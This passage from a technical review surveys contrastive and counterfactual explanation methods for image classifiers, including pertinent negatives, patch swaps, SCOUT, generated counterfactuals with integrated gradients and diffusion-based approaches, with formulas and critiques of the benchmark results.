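With the usual penalty, the network probably still used the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Maps for the correct class could not have revealed this, because the malignant training images had no patch to mark. The second penalty raised accuracy on images without patches to that of a network trained without the bias, but roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

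This approach shows which patterns count against a class in general. To explain how the network classified a particular photograph, a method has to add the missing feature to the image.

### Adding the smallest missing part

Doctors use the term "pertinent negative" for a symptom whose absence matters to a diagnosis. A cough, a cold and a fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but a patient who has these without sputum or chills probably has flu. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, look for the equivalent in an image, which is the smallest addition δ that changes the predicted class:

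$$\min_{\delta}\; c\, f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|x+\delta - \mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

The first term is large while the original class is still ahead, and the next two keep the addition small and confined to few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the last term favours additions that look natural. For a handwritten 3, the method found a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5. The network therefore classified the image as a 3 partly because that line was missing.

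Dhurandhar and colleagues report that the additions changed the class every time, but the search only keeps additions that do so. Expert opinion is better evidence. Specialists accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives for 45 invoices that a network had sorted by fraud risk. The other methods in the comparison produced nothing equivalent.

In this form, the search settles on whichever class is easiest to reach, so the user can't choose the foil. The search also needs a pixel value that represents the absence of a feature. Black works for digits, but Hesse and colleagues object that black pixels in a photograph can be meaningful. Dhurandhar and colleagues think pertinent negatives are most useful for similar classes, because a microwave lacks too many of an aeroplane's features to list.

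### Borrowing the missing part from another picture

If the user does name a foil, a real picture of it can supply the missing feature. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) divide the original picture and the foil picture into the cells of a late layer, 7 by 7 for their bird network. They try replacing each cell of the original with each cell of the foil picture, 2,401 combinations in all. They keep the swap that raises the foil's probability most, and repeat until the prediction changes. This took 5.3 swaps on average for similar species and 7.4 for random ones.

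In one of their examples, the network labelled a red-winged blackbird "bronzed cowbird" in a photograph where the red wing spot was hard to see. With the correct species as the foil, the method copied in a red spot from another photograph. A map of the original photograph could not have shown this. In a less successful case, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

A swap both removes and adds something. If replacing a smooth head with a crested one changes the prediction, the cause may be the new crest or the loss of the smooth head. Hesse and colleagues confirmed this with images that differed only in whether they contained a green pixel. Swapping let them locate the pixel but not determine whether its presence or absence mattered.

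In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) swap only matching parts, which avoids mismatches such as pairing a head with legs. They also use several pictures of the foil. This made the explanations 27% more consistent than a competing method's and about ten times faster to compute.

In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos don't swap anything. They multiply three maps of the same picture:

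$$D_{A,B} = L^{A}\,\big(\max L^{B} - L^{B}\big)\,L^{\text{conf}}$$

The first two factors are large where the picture supports A but not B, much like the formula Zhang and Lim used for voices. $L^{\text{conf}}$, a map of the network's confidence, sharpens the result. The method then does the same for a picture of B, with the classes reversed. A crest missing from the first bird can therefore show up in the map of the second. But the method does not test whether adding the crest would change the prediction.

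They compared their maps with Goyal's swaps on CUB-200, whose labels describe each part of each species. Precision here measures how often the highlighted parts differ between the two species.

| Network and foil | Swaps | *SCOUT* |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, random species | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| VGG16, similar species | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50, random species | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, similar species | 0.57 | 0.60 |

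These scores are less impressive than they look, because the benchmark counted 80% of all combinations of a part and two species as real differences. Picking bird parts at random would probably score about 0.8 if the species were also chosen at random. The gain in speed is clearer. On VGG16, *SCOUT* processed 26.5 images per second, compared with 0.02 for the swaps.

Both groups also used their explanations to teach people to tell birds apart. In Goyal and colleagues' study, 26 graduate students scored 78.8% after seeing swaps, 74.3% after seeing Grad-CAM maps and 71.1% after being told only whether their answers were right. The difference between swaps and Grad-CAM could easily be due to chance.

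Wang and Vasconcelos taught people to distinguish two warblers that can't be told apart by colour alone. Before the lesson, every learner answered "don't know". After ten pairs of pictures with the distinguishing regions highlighted, learners got 95% right, compared with 77% for those who saw the whole pictures and 60% for those who saw random regions highlighted. The distinguishing regions helped, but the test doesn't show what the contrast added, because no group saw ordinary attribution maps.

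### Generating a picture of the foil

A real picture of another bird also differs in pose, lighting and background. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, instead generate a version of the same picture that belongs to the foil class. For each pair of classes, they train a cycle-GAN, which learns to translate pictures of one class into the other and back. They keep a translation only if the classifier gives the foil a probability of at least 0.8. Most of the background stays the same, so the two pictures are close to the matched pair that Lipton's Difference Condition requires.

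Integrated gradients can then run from the real picture *x* to the generated one, $x^B$:

$$(x^B_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p_B\big(x + t(x^B - x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

A pixel that shows sky in one picture and a crest in the other can now receive an attribution. The path can also activate detectors that are inactive in the photograph. For example, if tall grass hides an elephant's trunk in the photograph but the generated picture shows it clearly, the trunk detector becomes active along the path and its contribution appears in the map.

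To test a map, Eckstein and colleagues copied the highlighted pixels from the real picture into the generated one and measured how much the original class's probability recovered. They repeated this for increasingly large areas and averaged the recovery into a score of at most 1.

| Method | Digits | Synapses | Missing shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
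| Integrated gradients, generated picture | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT, ordinary | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT, generated picture | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Plain difference between the pictures | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Random map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The images in the last column each contain two of three shapes, and the class is the missing shape. Ordinary integrated gradients did no better on these images than a random map. Using the generated picture raised the score to 0.91, but subtracting one picture from the other also scored 0.91, so the attribution method added nothing beyond what the generator provided.

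The synapses are a harder case. These are electron microscope images from a fly's brain, classified by the chemical the synapse releases, which a network can recognise but human experts cannot. Here DeepLIFT scored 0.79 and plain subtraction only 0.63. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) suggests that this is because generated pictures contain many small changes that hardly affect the prediction, and subtraction shows all of them. That paper also uses a generated picture as the baseline for medical images.

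The comparison put ordinary maps at a disadvantage, because the test requires a map that marks what the generator changed, and the ordinary methods did not take the generated picture as input.

### A baseline from the foil class

Taking the baseline from real examples of the foil requires less computation. Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* for microscope slides of tumours, which a network processes as thousands of small patches. For a slide with a tumour, they drew the baseline from patches of 30 tumour-free slides. They argue that an all-zero baseline may have an unintended meaning for such a network, and that an average over the dataset is biased towards the most common class.

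They also changed the quantity that the method explains. Their attributions add up to the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{CIG}_i = \|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2$$

Despite the method's name, this does not cancel shared evidence. If there are two logits and the tissue raises both by 3, the total is 9 + 9 = 18, although the probabilities stay the same. The total is also 18 if the tissue raises one logit by 3 and lowers the other by 3.

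Vu and colleagues started with patches from the opposite class, replaced them with the slide's highest-rated patches, and scored how soon the network gave the right answer. On breast cancer slides, their method scored 0.950 with one network, compared with 0.891 for ordinary integrated gradients, but with a simpler network the scores were 0.965 and 0.962. The largest gain was for one type of lung cancer, from 0.396 to 0.603. All the versions of integrated gradients used the same baseline, so these gains come from the squared distance. The experiment doesn't show whether a foil-class baseline is better than an ordinary one.

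### What the answer now depends on

An ordinary contrastive map needs only the network, the photograph and, for some methods, a baseline. Methods for missing evidence also need a generator, a reference picture or a set of foil examples, and changing any of these can change the explanation.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference picture affects the explanation. The best swap changed the same cell of the original picture 78% of the time when they used different pictures of the same foil, and 42% of the time when they changed the foil. So the choice of picture matters less than the choice of foil, but it still changes where the explanation points in about a fifth of cases.

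A common way to avoid relying on a single baseline is to average over many. Averaging makes the result more stable, but the user still has to decide which images to average. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several averaging methods, but defines its own reference by the network's output probabilities instead of choosing a particular image.

Generators can fail in more ways. A network with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs of classes, far too many to train a separate cycle-GAN for each. Eckstein and colleagues discard images that the generator fails to translate, which may bias the results, and they warn that a generator may reproduce only some of the features that distinguish a class. They also doubt that a generator could turn a mouse into a tree, so this approach is least likely to work for very different classes, where ordinary maps are least informative.

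Newer generators remove some of these limits. Diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise, have become the standard choice, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026). A classifier can steer a single diffusion model towards any of its classes, so each pair of classes no longer needs its own generator. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) uses an attribution map to choose the region and a diffusion model to redraw it. If the map hardly depends on the class, the diffusion model may redraw the wrong part of the image.

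Adjusting pixels directly until the prediction changes tends to produce changes that nobody can see, as Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*. They instead search among the images that a generator can produce, and then score how much named attributes of the picture have changed.

A realistic image may still reflect what the generator has learned about the classes rather than what the classifier uses. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* reports that three independent classifiers responded to its generated tissue images in the intended direction. This is good evidence that the changes are relevant to the diagnosis, but weaker evidence that they explain one particular classifier, which may rely on features the others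 don't use.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) does not use a classifier. It separates the features that healthy people and patients share from those specific to each group, and swaps only the specific ones. The paper presents the absence of a classifier as an advantage, since a classifier's biases then can't affect the pictures. But someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a mark left by the scanner needs an explanation that reflects the classifier's biases.
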